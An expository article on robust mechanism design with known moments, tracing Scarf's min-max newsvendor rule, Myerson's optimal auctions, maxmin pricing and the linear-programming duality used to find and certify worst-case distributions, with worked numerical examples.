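# Robust mechanism design with known moments, from Scarf's newsvendor to auctions

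## What it means to design for the worst case

In robust mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, researchers look for selling rules, contracts and other incentive schemes that work well even when the designer does not know every detail of the situation. In one strand, the designer knows only a few moments of a distribution and chooses the option with the best worst-case result across all distributions with those moments. A moment is the average of a power of a random quantity. The mean is the first moment, and the variance follows from the first two. Herbert Scarf solved the first well-known problem of this kind in 1958, for a shopkeeper deciding how much to stock. Economists, computer scientists and operations researchers later applied the idea to prices, auctions and sales of several goods.

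Suppose a seller has one object and one possible buyer. She knows that buyers of this kind value the object at 50 on average, and that none of them values it above 100. She knows nothing else, and she has to name a price. At least four very different markets fit what she knows:

| How buyers value the object | Best price | Expected revenue at the best price | Expected revenue at a price of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
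| All at 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half at 0, half at 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 in 51 at 49, 1 in 51 at 100 | 49 | 49 | about 1 |

A buyer whose value equals the price buys. A price of 50 is the best price in the first and third markets, earns half the possible revenue in the second, and earns almost nothing in the fourth. The seller cannot tell from the average which market she is in.

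The seller could try to find out more, but that is not always practical. Suzdaltsev (2020), in *An Optimal Distributionally Robust Auction*, gives several reasons why a seller may lack a full distribution. The good may be new. Even for an old good, estimating a whole density from data is hard, especially for several buyers at once. And a seller with a decent feel for her market may still be unable to express it as a formula, as the standard theory requires.

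### What the standard theory requires

The standard theory comes from Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). A seller has one object and faces one or more bidders. Each bidder knows her own value, the most she would pay, but the seller knows only the probability distribution from which it is drawn.

A mechanism is a rule that determines, from the bidders' reports, who gets the object and who pays what. The simplest is a posted price, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Any mechanism must satisfy two constraints. Participation requires that each bidder be at least as well off taking part as staying away, and incentive compatibility requires that no bidder gain by misreporting her value. By the revelation principle, the seller loses nothing by considering only mechanisms that ask bidders for their values and get honest answers. For any other game, she can ask for the values, work out how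 each bidder would have played, and carry out the result. A bidder would gain nothing by lying, because it would have the same effect as playing the original game differently.

Both constraints come in a weaker and a stronger form. Incentive compatibility is Bayesian if honesty is a bidder's best strategy on average, given what she believes about the others. It is dominant-strategy if honesty is best whatever the others do. The participation constraint can likewise hold on average or in every outcome, and in the second case no bidder ever regrets taking part. The stronger forms matter a good deal to a seller who is unsure what the bidders believe, because they do not depend on those beliefs.

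In the second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy because a bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. If she values the object at 70 and the highest rival bid is 60, an honest bid wins at a price of 60, and bidding lower can only lose her a profitable purchase. If the highest rival bid is 80, bidding above 80 would win her the object at a loss of 10. A seller can add a reserve price, the lowest price she will accept. The winner then pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.

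Myerson's question was which mechanism, out of all of them, earns the most. His answer runs through a quantity now called the virtual value. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that a bidder's value is at most $t$, and $f(t)$ for the density at $t$. The virtual value of a bidder with value $t$ is

$$t-\frac{1-F(t)}{f(t)}.$$

The virtual value is easiest to understand as the extra revenue per new buyer from lowering a posted price a little. At a price of $t$, a small cut brings in the buyers who value the object at just under $t$, and each of them pays about $t$. But everyone who would have bought anyway, a share $1-F(t)$, now pays less too. The virtual value is $t$ minus this loss per new buyer. A seller who has no use for the object should keep cutting the price while the virtual value is positive and stop when it reaches zero.

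For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, $F(t)=t/100$ and $f(t)=1/100$, so the virtual value is $t-(100-t)=2t-100$. This is zero at 50, so a seller facing one buyer should post a price of 50, which sells half the time and earns 25 on average. For several such bidders with independent values, Myerson proved that the best mechanism of any kind is a second-price auction with a reserve of 50. With two bidders, the reserve leaves the object unsold one time in four, even though both bidders want it, but it raises the seller's expected revenue from about 33 to about 42. The optimal reserve stays at 50 however many bidders there are, which is not always true in the worst-case theory.

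When a seller knows the distribution of a single buyer's value, one fixed price is the best she can do. Carroll (2018), in the survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, credits this result to Riley and Zeckhauser (1983). The result no longer holds when the distribution is unknown.

The virtual value depends on both $F$ and $f$, and the seller, who knows only two numbers, has neither. Myerson's article ends with the old warning of "garbage-in, garbage-out" and recommends sensitivity analysis. He also noted that the payment rule does not contain the densities, so if the seller gets them wrong, the bidders still have every reason to take part and to be honest. The error reduces only her revenue, and the table above gives an idea of how much she can lose.

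### Too much common knowledge

The damage can go further when bidders' values are correlated. Myerson gives an example with two bidders, each of whom values the object at either 10 or 100 and expects the other to share her value with probability 2/3. The seller charges 100 if anyone reports 100, and 10 if both report 10. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a bet on the rival's report: she pays the seller 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival reports 10. For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet is worth $\frac13(-30)+\frac23(15)=0$. For a bidder with value 100 who reports 10, it is worth $\frac23(-30)+\frac13(15)=-15$, which cancels her expected gain from lying. Both bidders therefore report honestly, and the seller collects 70 on average, which is the full expected value of the object to the bidder who values it most.

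If the seller is wrong about the 2/3 and the two values are in fact independent, with 10 and 100 equally likely, the bet costs an honest low bidder 7.5 on average, so she will not take part. Carroll points out that such a scheme requires the seller to know the distribution and to be confident that the buyers know it too. Nobody proposed the scheme for actual use. Economists treat it as a sign that something is wrong with a model that assumes this much shared knowledge.

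A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson complained that game theory assumed too much common knowledge. He accepted treating the rules of trade as common knowledge, since they usually are, but objected to treating one player's probabilities about another's preferences in the same way. He expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013) open *Robust virtual implementation* with this passage. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, took up the complaint in almost the same terms and studied what a designer can achieve when agents may hold a much wider range of beliefs.

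A seller may not know what the bidders believe about each other, and she may not know the distribution of their values. Wilson's passage was about the first problem, but people now usually use "Wilson doctrine" to mean that a good mechanism should not depend on fine details such as the exact distribution of values. Wilson told Carroll that he agreed with this in spirit but was surprised to get the credit. With a dominant-strategy mechanism, the seller does not need to know the bidders' beliefs, but if she does not know the distribution of values, she still needs some other way to choose a mechanism.

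### The maxmin problem

The approach starts with the seller's ambiguity set, written $\mathcal{A}$, which contains every distribution consistent with what she knows. In the opening example, it contains every distribution on the range from 0 to 100 with mean 50, including the four in the table and infinitely many others. Suzdaltsev calls such a pair of facts, a mean and a bound, the seller's "sparse educated guess".

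Next comes an imagined opponent, nature, who picks the worst distribution from the ambiguity set. If $R(M,F)$ is the expected revenue of mechanism $M$ when values follow distribution $F$, then the guarantee of $M$ is the lowest revenue nature can force, $\min_{F\in\mathcal{A}}R(M,F)$. The maxmin rule is to choose the mechanism with the highest guarantee:

$$\max_{M}\ \min_{F\in\mathcal{A}}\ R(M,F).$$

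When the payoff is a cost, as it is in some inventory problems, the two operations swap places and the rule becomes min-max.

The price of 50 shows how harsh the criterion can be. Nature's reply to it resembles the last row of the table. Move the 49 up towards 50, shrink the group at 100 to keep the mean in place, and the revenue falls towards zero. A price of 50 therefore guarantees nothing, although it is the best price in two of the four markets. (Revenue only approaches zero here and never gets there, which is why articles often write "inf" and "sup" for "min" and "max".)

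In the maxmin problem, the seller commits to a mechanism first and nature responds with a distribution, and this order can matter. Che (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Auction Design under Mean Constraints*, instead has the seller and nature move at the same time in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A saddle point of that game is a mechanism and a distribution that are each a best reply to the other. If one exists, the order of moves makes no difference, and its mechanism solves the maxmin problem. Much of the work in this literature consists of finding such pairs or constructing a dual certificate, a polynomial in the unknown value that proves a given distribution is the worst.

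Designing for the worst case is useful only if the seller knows enough about the bidders' values. Suppose she knew only that values lie between 0 and 100. Nature would set every value to 0, every mechanism would earn nothing, and the worst-case criterion would rank them all equally. Knowing the mean prevents this. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen (2022), in *Distributional Robustness*, describe the modelling problem as one of balancing the powers of the seller and nature, since a seller who faces too strong an adversary gets a trivial answer. With several bidders, the model must also specify whether nature can correlate their values in any way it likes or must keep them independent. The answers differ, so later sections treat the two cases separately.

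### Why anyone would choose this way

The decision-theoretic basis comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They started with assumptions about how a person ranks uncertain options and derived the formula behind the ranking. Most of the assumptions are standard, such as completeness and transitivity. The two that matter most are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone indifferent between two options find a mixture of them at least as good as either, because mixing hedges. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportions, leave their order unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose ranking meets all the assumptions behaves as if she held a closed, convex set of probability distributions and judged each option by its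 lowest expected utility over that set.

A set is convex if any blend of two members is also a member. The seller's ambiguity set is convex because a blend of two distributions with mean 50 also has mean 50. Suzdaltsev notes that the set is not convex if the seller knows that several bidders draw their values independently from one common but unknown distribution. If that distribution may be either low or high, blending the two cases makes the bidders' values tend to be high or low together, so they are no longer independent. The maxmin problem still makes sense there, but it loses this justification.

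Hardly anyone makes decisions by imagining the worst possible case, but Carroll does not consider this a serious objection, because hardly anyone maximises against a complete probability distribution either, and real sellers fall somewhere in between. Carroll also suggests a looser reading, in which the maxmin problem is a way of showing that a mechanism gives a solid guarantee with little information, whether or not any seller consciously thinks like this. That reading seems safer. The worst case can be an odd distribution like the one in the last row of the table, and a seller who is sure that her market looks nothing like it has information she left out of the ambiguity set. She should add it, for example as a second moment, and solve the problem again.

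Two other criteria compare the seller's revenue with what she could earn if she were better informed. Regret is the revenue she loses relative to a seller who knows the distribution or, in some articles, the buyer's actual value. The competitive ratio is the share of a better-informed seller's revenue that a mechanism earns in the worst case.

### The running example

From here on, all amounts are divided by 100. Each buyer's value for the good lies between 0 and 1 and has mean 1/2, and the seller gets no value from keeping it. Myerson's seller, who knows that values are uniformly distributed over this range, earns 0.25 on average from a single buyer by posting a price of 0.5. The later sections compute what each kind of mechanism guarantees a seller who knows only the range and the mean.

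## Scarf's rule for how much to stock

A newsvendor buys her papers in the morning, before she knows how many people will want one, and by evening the unsold copies are worthless. The newsvendor problem applies to any stock that a firm buys once and cannot restock in time. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, worked out the best stock for a firm that knows the probability distribution of demand. Scarf (1958), in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, supposed that the firm knows only the mean and variance of demand.

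Scarf solved for the quantity a shop should stock when it takes the selling price as given and does not know how many customers will come. The seller in the opening example instead has to price a single object without knowing what it is worth to the buyer.

Let the shop pay $c$ for each unit and sell it for a higher price $p$. Demand $D$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it cannot be negative. If the shop orders $Q$ units, it sells whichever is smaller, the order or the demand, so its expected profit is

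$$p\,E[\min(Q,D)]-cQ.$$

Suppose first that the shop knows the distribution $F$ and is wondering whether to order one more unit. The unit costs $c$ for certain and brings in $p$ only if demand turns out to exceed $Q$. It is therefore worth buying as long as $p$ times the chance of selling it is more than $c$, and the best order satisfies

$$F(Q)=\frac{p-c}{p}.$$

The right-hand side is the critical ratio, and textbooks call the order that solves the equation the critical fractile. A shop that pays 4 per unit and charges 10 has a critical ratio of 0.6, so it should order enough to cover demand 60% of the time. If demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, it should order about 108 units. The shop in Scarf's problem cannot calculate its order this way because it does not know $F$.

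### The worst demand for a given order

Write $(D-Q)^+$ for the shortage, which is $D-Q$ when demand exceeds the order and zero otherwise. Sales equal demand minus the shortage, so the expected profit is

$$(p-c)\mu-c(Q-\mu)-p\,E(D-Q)^+.$$

The shop knows every term except the last, so the worst distribution for a given order is the one with the largest expected shortage. Counting leftovers and lost sales as costs gives the min-max problem in Scarf's title.

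The shop could not rely on the mean alone. Demand could be zero almost always and enormous once in a long while, and then hardly any unit would sell, whatever the shop ordered. Knowing the variance rules this out, because rare and enormous demands would make it too large.

Gallego and Moon (1993), in *The distribution free newsboy problem*, found a very short proof of how large the expected shortage can be. It starts from the identity

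$$(D-Q)^+=\tfrac12\big(|D-Q|+(D-Q)\big).$$

If demand exceeds the order, the two terms in the bracket are equal, and if it falls short, they cancel. The average of $D-Q$ is $\mu-Q$. The average of $|D-Q|$ is at most the square root of the average of $(D-Q)^2$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the average of $(D-Q)^2$ is $\sigma^2+(Q-\mu)^2$. Hence

$$E(D-Q)^+\le\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(Q-\mu)^2}-(Q-\mu)\Big).$$

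This bound would be too pessimistic if no distribution reached it. The only inequality in the proof becomes an equality when $|D-Q|$ always has the same size, so nature needs a demand that is always the same distance above or below the order. Call that distance $r=\sqrt{\sigma^2+(Q-\mu)^2}$. Demand is then either $Q-r$ or $Q+r$, and for the mean to come out right the higher value must have probability $\frac12\big(1-\frac{Q-\mu}{r}\big)$. The variance is then automatically $\sigma^2$. So the bound is exact, as long as $Q-r$ is not negative. (The parabola $(D-Q+r)^2/4r$ is a dual certificate for the same result. It never drops below the shortage and touches it at exactly these two demands.)

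### The order and its guarantee

With the worst shortage put into the profit formula, the guarantee of an order $Q$ is

$$(p-c)\mu-c(Q-\mu)-\frac p2\big(r-(Q-\mu)\big).$$

Setting its slope in $Q$ to zero gives $\frac{Q-\mu}{r}=\frac{p-2c}{p}$. Solving this for $Q$ gives Scarf's rule,

$$Q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right),$$

and the guaranteed profit is

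$$(p-c)\mu-\sigma\sqrt{c(p-c)}.$$

If the price is more than twice the cost, the shop orders more than the mean demand, and the order grows as demand becomes less certain. If the price is less than twice the cost, it orders less than the mean. If the price is exactly twice the cost, it orders the mean, and the standard deviation drops out of the rule.

According to *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model* (Du, Han and Zuluaga, 2012), Scarf interpreted the guarantee as the profit from selling the mean demand, minus a loss due to incomplete information. This slightly overstates the role of incomplete information, because demand would still vary if the shop knew its distribution, and that variation causes most of the loss in the example below.

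Suppose the shop has a cost of 4, a price of 10, and demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The cost and price are plain amounts of money, not divided by 100. Here $\sqrt{6/4}$ is about 1.225 and $\sqrt{4/6}$ about 0.816, so the order is $100+15\times0.408$, or about 106.1. The guaranteed expected profit is $600-30\sqrt{24}$, or about 453. The worst-case demand is 75.5 with probability 0.6 and 136.7 with probability 0.4. The shop then takes in 755 or 1,061, which averages 877.5, and subtracting the 424.5 it paid for the stock leaves the guaranteed 453.

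The probability of 0.6 again equals the critical ratio, as it does at every cost and price for which the rule gives a positive order. Any unit between the 76th and the 136th sells with probability 0.4, so it brings in 4 on average, which equals its cost. A shop that knew it faced this demand would therefore maximize its expected profit with any order in that range, including 106.1. Since the distribution is also nature's best reply to an order of 106.1, the order and the distribution form a saddle point.

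If demand is in fact normal, Scarf's order earns 484.0 on average, about 0.03% less than the 484.1 earned by the best order, 107.6. An order of 107.6 guarantees 452.9, almost the same as the roughly 453 that Scarf's order guarantees, so a shop with these figures can use either rule. Scarf's guarantee is 147 below 600, but even a shop that knew its demand to be normal would fall 116 short of 600 on average.

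The newsvendor's profit changes only a little when demand changes a little, so a small shift cannot wipe it out the way it could wipe out the profit from the price of 50 in the opening example.

The agreement breaks down when the critical ratio is close to 1, as it is for an item that sells for much more than it costs. Scarf compared his order with the best order for a normal approximation to Poisson demand, the standard model for customers who arrive independently. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) redrew his comparison for a mean and variance of 50 in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*. The two orders are close for critical ratios between 0.05 and 0.95. At 0.95, Scarf's rule orders about 65 units and the normal approximation about 62, but at 0.99 the orders are about 85 and 66.

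### When the shop should order nothing

The guaranteed profit falls steadily as the standard deviation rises. For the same shop, with its mean demand of 100:

| Standard deviation of demand | Order | Guaranteed profit | Worst demand, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 106.1 | 453.0 | 75.5 or 136.7 |
| 60 | 112.2 | 306.1 | 51.0 or 173.5 |
| 100 | 120.4 | 110.1 | 18.3 or 222.5 |
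| 122 | 124.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 or 249.4 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | any |

The order climbs to 125 and then drops to zero, at a standard deviation of about 122.5. At that point the lower of the two worst demands has reached zero and cannot go any further down. Nature can still reply with a demand of zero with probability $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ and of $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/\mu$ otherwise, which has the right mean and variance. Against that demand each unit sells with probability at most $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, so its expected profit is at most

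$$\frac{p\,\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}-c.$$

This is negative exactly when $(\sigma/\mu)^2$ is greater than $(p-c)/c$. A single demand distribution then makes every positive order lose money, so the most the shop can guarantee is zero profit, by ordering nothing.

All of this depends on demand being non-negative. If demand could be negative (if customers could return more than they bought), the formula for $Q^*$ would still give an order even when the guarantee was below zero, and ordering nothing would not be safe either. Accounts differ on who extended the rule to non-negative demand. Du and colleagues and Das and colleagues include the zero order in their statements of Scarf's theorem, while Park (2015), in *Min-Max Stochastic Optimization with Applications to the Single-Period Inventory Control Problem*, credits Gallego and Moon with the extension.

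*A Note on the Inventory Management of High Risk Items* (Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran, 2002) describes a semiconductor product whose weekly demand averaged 207 units with a standard deviation of 459. Almost three quarters of the weeks had fewer than 100 orders, and a few had more than 1,000. Each unit cost \$5 and sold for \$10, and the firm could get \$3 back for a leftover. The salvage value changes Scarf's rule only slightly, because a leftover unit now costs the firm \$2 instead of $c$. The firm should order nothing if $\sigma/\mu$ exceeds $\sqrt{5/2}$, or about 1.6. Here the ratio was 2.2, so the rule is to order nothing.

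A manager who assumed normal demand would order 467 units and lose \$291 a week on average on the actual demand record. A manager who used the same normal curve but wanted to cover demand 95% of the time would order 1,400 and lose \$1,583. Ordering nothing, as Scarf's rule recommends, is better than either, but it gives up the average profit of \$63 that an order of 100 would have earned on the same record.

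Whether to give it up depends on what the firm knows about demand. The same report has an artificial example with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 200. Suppose that demand is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the bell curve, and that the manager knows this. She orders 61 units and makes about \$1,800. If she is wrong about the shape but right about the two moments, she can lose about \$3,300 on the same order. She can't tell these cases apart if she knows only the mean and variance. But if she has a long record of past demand, it seems odd to use only its mean and variance.

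### Two demands and nothing in between

No real shop has demand that is always either 75.5 or 136.7. Wang, Glynn and Ye, whom Das and colleagues quote, object that such worst cases are often unrealistic and worry that a shop preparing for them will do badly in the situations it is likely to meet. In their numerical work, the gap between Scarf's order and the best order was noticeable when demand was exponential, a skewed distribution with many small values and a few large ones.

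Suppose demand at the example shop is exponential with mean 100, so its standard deviation is also 100. The best order is 91.6 units, which earns 233.5 on average. Scarf's order is 120.4 units and earns 218.4, about 6% less, but it raises the guaranteed average profit from 91.6 to 110.1. Some shopkeepers would accept that trade and others would not, but neither choice would be disastrous.

Das and colleagues answer the objection by separating the order from the demand that nature picks. What the shop acts on is the order, and an ordinary calculation with a smooth distribution leads to the same one. When a shop knows the distribution, its expected shortage falls by the probability $P(D>Q)$ for each extra unit it orders. One can run this backwards. Treat the worst expected shortage as if it belonged to a single distribution, take its slope, and read off what that distribution must be. For a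 demand $w$ of at least $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/2\mu$ the result is

$$F^*(w)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{w-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+(w-\mu)^2}}\right),$$

and the remaining probability sits on a demand of zero. Costs and prices do not appear in it. A shop that believed in $F^*$ and ordered the critical fractile would place Scarf's order whatever its cost and price. In the example, $F^*(106.1)$ is 0.6, as it should be.

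The formula describes a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, cut off at the bottom. It looks roughly like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, demand exceeds 200 about 0.04% of the time under a normal distribution and about 2% of the time under $F^*$. The tail is so heavy that the variance of $F^*$ is infinite. The heavy tail explains the large orders at critical ratios near 1, where the shop is stocking for its rarest and busiest days.

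Das and colleagues credit the basic observation to Müller and Stoyan and to Gallego, and add the version for non-negative demand. Park reaches it through the convex order: $F^*$ gives every convex function of demand, including the newsvendor's cost, at least as high an average as any distribution in the ambiguity set does.

This defence shows that a shop can place Scarf's order without believing that demand takes only two values. But $F^*$ is not in the ambiguity set, because the shop knows that the variance of demand is finite, so the order still looks like that of someone with a rather pessimistic view of the tails. The defence is stronger where demand is heavy-tailed, and Das and colleagues collect evidence that it sometimes is. Their examples include the calls that AT&T's customers received in one day, the sales of American bestsellers from 1895 to 1965, and the demand for a European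 carmaker's spare parts. For the calls and the books, a heavy tail fits clearly better than an exponential one, though statisticians could not settle which heavy-tailed distribution fits best. Das and colleagues also mixed a small amount of heavy-tailed demand into exponential and lognormal demand. At high critical ratios, the robust order then did better than the order that was best for the unmixed distribution.

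They then replace the variance with another moment, so the shop knows the mean of $D$ and the mean of $D^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ greater than 1. If $\alpha$ is less than 2, the ambiguity set includes distributions with infinite variance, and a larger $\alpha$ restricts the set to lighter tails. Two features of Scarf's solution remain. However large $\alpha$ is, there is a critical ratio below which the shop should order nothing. And when the critical ratio is close to 1, the robust order is also the best order for a distribution whose tail follows a power law with exponent of about $\alpha$, just as Scarf's order is best for a tail that shrinks like $1/w^2$.

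The neat formula does not carry over. With the variance, the worst case comes from a quadratic equation, which can always be solved with square roots. With $\alpha=5$ it comes from an equation of the fifth degree, which in general has no solution in roots. Das and colleagues instead give upper and lower bounds on the worst expected shortage, and the ratio of the bounds tends to 1 as the order grows. Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Verseveldt (2024), in *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand*, find exact worst cases for a wide class of measures of spread, and these again put all the probability on two points. Their problem differs in that demand can be negative, which Das and colleagues rule out.

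### How the rule spread

One early use was for stock that a firm reorders repeatedly. *A Min-Max Inventory Model* (1966) considers a firm that orders at regular intervals to bring its stock up to a fixed level, with unpredictable delivery times. Because the true best interval and level could not be found, the article chooses them to minimise the average cost under the worst distribution of the stock deficit with a given mean and variance.

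Gallego and Moon's article did the most to make the rule known. Besides the short proof, it contains four extensions, one of which gives the shop a second chance to buy. Suppose the shop in the example can buy missing units for 7 each after seeing the demand. A shortage then costs it 7 a unit instead of the full price of 10, so the same algebra applies with 7 in place of $p$. The first order falls from 106 to 96, and the guarantee rises from 453 to 496.

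A shop with empty shelves that faces a fixed ordering cost should order if the guarantee is larger than that cost. The example shop would therefore pay a fixed cost of up to 453 to place an order.

With random yield, some delivered units are unusable. If each unit is good with the same probability, independently of the others, the variance in the number of good units adds to the variance of demand under the square root, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

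When a shop stocks several items on a limited budget, it can find the worst case for each item separately, because its expected profit is the sum of the items' expected profits, however their demands are related. It can then apply Scarf's rule to each item with all the unit costs scaled up by a common factor, and raise the factor until the total order fits the budget.

Others changed the shop's aims. Park notes that Alfares and Elmorra added a penalty for each customer the shop can't serve, and Perakis and Roels minimised regret instead of maximising the guarantee. Du and colleagues modelled a risk-averse seller, who subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation of her profit from her expected profit. The best order still has a closed formula, which reduces to Scarf's when the multiple is zero. In the example, a multiple of 1 moves the order closer to the mean, from 106 to 104. If the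 multiple is large enough, the seller orders nothing.

Scarf later did very different work in economics. But in *Inventory theory* (2002), his recollections for the fiftieth anniversary issue of the journal *Operations Research*, he discusses the min-max order before any of his other contributions, as Du and colleagues point out.

Kleer and colleagues treat stocking and pricing side by side. In both problems the worst-case distribution has two points, one on each side of the mean. To choose an order, the shop needs a bound on the expected shortage, while the seller setting a price needs a bound on the probability that the buyer's value is at least that price.

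## How a worst-case distribution is found and proved

Suppose a seller charges 1/4 for her object. She knows that buyers' values lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The uniform distribution on this range has these moments, and under it three buyers in four would pay the price. Other distributions have them too, and the seller wants to know the lowest share of buyers she can count on. She can look for low shares by trying out distributions, but she can't prove this way that no distribution gives a lower one, because there are infinitely many to try. The proof comes from linear programming and takes the same form in most articles on known moments.

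### Nature's problem and its dual

Let $r(v)$ be the seller's payoff from a buyer with value $v$. For the chance of a sale, $r$ is 1 if the buyer buys and 0 if she doesn't. Nature solves

$$\min_F\ E_F[r(V)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_F[V^i]=m_i,\quad i=1,\dots,N,$$

where $m_1,\dots,m_N$ are the known moments. This is a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities that nature puts on the possible values, and both the payoff and the constraints are weighted sums of those probabilities. The only unusual feature is that there are infinitely many unknowns, one for each value.

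Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the unknowns of the dual are the coefficients of a polynomial $q(v)=c_0+c_1v+\dots+c_Nv^N$, and the problem is

$$\max_q\ E[q(V)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad q(v)\le r(v)\ \text{for every possible } v.$$

The seller can work out the average of $q$ without knowing the distribution, because it equals $c_0+c_1m_1+\dots+c_Nm_N$. That makes the polynomial useful, and the proof that it bounds her payoff (weak duality) takes three lines:

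- $q(v)\le r(v)$ for every possible $v$.
- Therefore $E_F[q(V)]\le E_F[r(V)]$ for every $F$ in the ambiguity set.
- The left-hand side is the same number for all of them, so the guarantee is at least that number.

Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, give the same proof with the inequality reversed. They look for the highest possible probability of an event, so their polynomial lies above the payoff.

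The second line holds with equality only if $q$ and $r$ agree at every value in the support of $F$. This condition is called complementary slackness. To search for a worst-case distribution, we can therefore find a polynomial that lies below the payoff and touches it at some points, then check whether any distribution on those points has the required moments. If one does, it is a worst-case distribution, and the polynomial is its dual certificate.

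### A certificate for the chance of a sale

Take any price $p$ below the mean $\mu$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance. The payoff is 0 up to $p$ and 1 beyond it. A parabola that stays below this step and touches it on both levels has to pass through zero at $p$ and reach its peak, at height 1, somewhere to the right. Call the position of the peak $z$. Then

$$q(v)=1-\left(\frac{v-z}{z-p}\right)^2 .$$

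To the left of $p$ the parabola is negative, and to the right it is at most 1, so it never exceeds the payoff. Nature's distribution must put all its probability on $p$ and $z$. The mean and variance then determine the probability on $z$ and its position, $z=\mu+\sigma^2/(\mu-p)$.

To find the average of $q$, write $d$ for $\mu-p$. Then $z-\mu=\sigma^2/d$ and $z-p=(d^2+\sigma^2)/d$. The average of $(V-z)^2$ is $\sigma^2+\sigma^4/d^2$, and dividing it by $(z-p)^2$ gives $\sigma^2/(d^2+\sigma^2)$. Hence

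$$P(V>p)\ \ge\ \frac{(\mu-p)^2}{(\mu-p)^2+\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, $d$ is 1/4 and $z$ is 5/6, so the probability of a sale is at least 3/7, or about 43%. The worst distribution puts 4/7 of the buyers at 1/4 and 3/7 of them at 5/6. Its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/12, as required.

Chebyshev's inequality, the usual textbook tool for this kind of question, bounds the share of buyers at or below the price by $\sigma^2/(\mu-p)^2$. Here that bound is 4/3, which is no help because a share cannot exceed 1. Bertsimas and Popescu trace the sharper bound back at least to an exercise in a 1937 textbook by Uspensky and find it strange that later textbooks ignored it.

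The proof assumes that a buyer whose value equals the price doesn't buy, whereas the convention so far has been that she does. Under that convention, the distribution above is no longer bad for the seller, since everyone buys. Nature has to move the lower group to just below 1/4 and adjust the upper group slightly. The chance of a sale can then get arbitrarily close to 3/7 but never reach it. The guarantee stays the same, because the parabola also lies below the seller's payoff when the indifferent buyer buys.

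A linear program with finitely many unknowns always has an optimal solution if its value is bounded. Ryan and Ghate (2024), in *Infinite-dimensional linear programming with applications to economics*, explain that with infinitely many unknowns, guaranteeing a solution typically also requires a continuous objective and a compact feasible set. The jump in the payoff at $p$ violates the first condition. An unlimited range of values can violate the second, because nature can then move an ever smaller share of buyers to ever higher values.

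### How many values nature needs, and when the two problems agree

The worst distributions for the newsvendor and for the price of 1/4 both have two values. In general, if the seller knows $N$ moments, it is enough to consider distributions with at most $N+2$ values. A distribution's $N$ moments and average payoff are $N+1$ numbers, and each is an average over the distribution's values, weighted by their probabilities. By a theorem of Carathéodory, some distribution with at most $N+2$ values has the same $N+1$ averages. If a worst distribution exists, there is one with at most $N+1$ values, so three are enough when the mean and variance are known.

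Weak duality does not guarantee that the best polynomial bound equals the worst-case value. As Bertsimas and Popescu recount, Isii and Karlin showed independently in 1960 that the two are equal for a single random quantity if the known moments are in the interior of the set of possible moments, meaning that any small change to them still gives the moments of some distribution. Isii extended the result to several random quantities in 1963, and Smith derived it again in 1995, with new applications in finance and decision analysis.

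Moments on the boundary sharply restrict the possible distributions. If values lie between 0 and 1 with mean 1/2, for example, the variance can't exceed 1/4, and the only distribution with that variance puts half the buyers at 0 and half at 1. Isii proved that boundary moments of a single quantity determine the distribution uniquely. Duality still holds at the boundary if the polynomial only has to stay below the payoff at values that can occur under the remaining distributions.

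### Scarf's bound and the price of an option

For the newsvendor, nature wants the shortage $(D-Q)^+$ to be as large as possible, so the certificate must lie above the payoff. The parabola mentioned earlier is $(D-Q+r)^2/4r$, with $r=\sqrt{\sigma^2+(Q-\mu)^2}$. It is never negative, and

$$\frac{(D-Q+r)^2}{4r}-(D-Q)=\frac{(D-Q-r)^2}{4r}\ \ge 0,$$

so it is never below $D-Q$ either. Its average is Scarf's bound.

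If $Q-r$ is negative, demand can't take that value, and another parabola does the job. Let $z=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/\mu$ and

$$q(D)=\Big(1-\frac{2Q}{z}\Big)D+\frac{Q}{z^2}D^2 .$$

This parabola equals zero at $D=0$ and touches the line $D-Q$ at $D=z$. It exceeds $D-Q$ by $Q(1-D/z)^2$, so it lies above the line. It has to be non-negative only for demands that can occur, so it may slope upward at zero. The slope there is positive as long as $Q$ is less than $z/2$, and for larger $Q$ the first parabola applies. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2023) give both cases with their worst-case distributions in *Distributionally Robust Optimization under Mean-Covariance Ambiguity Set*.

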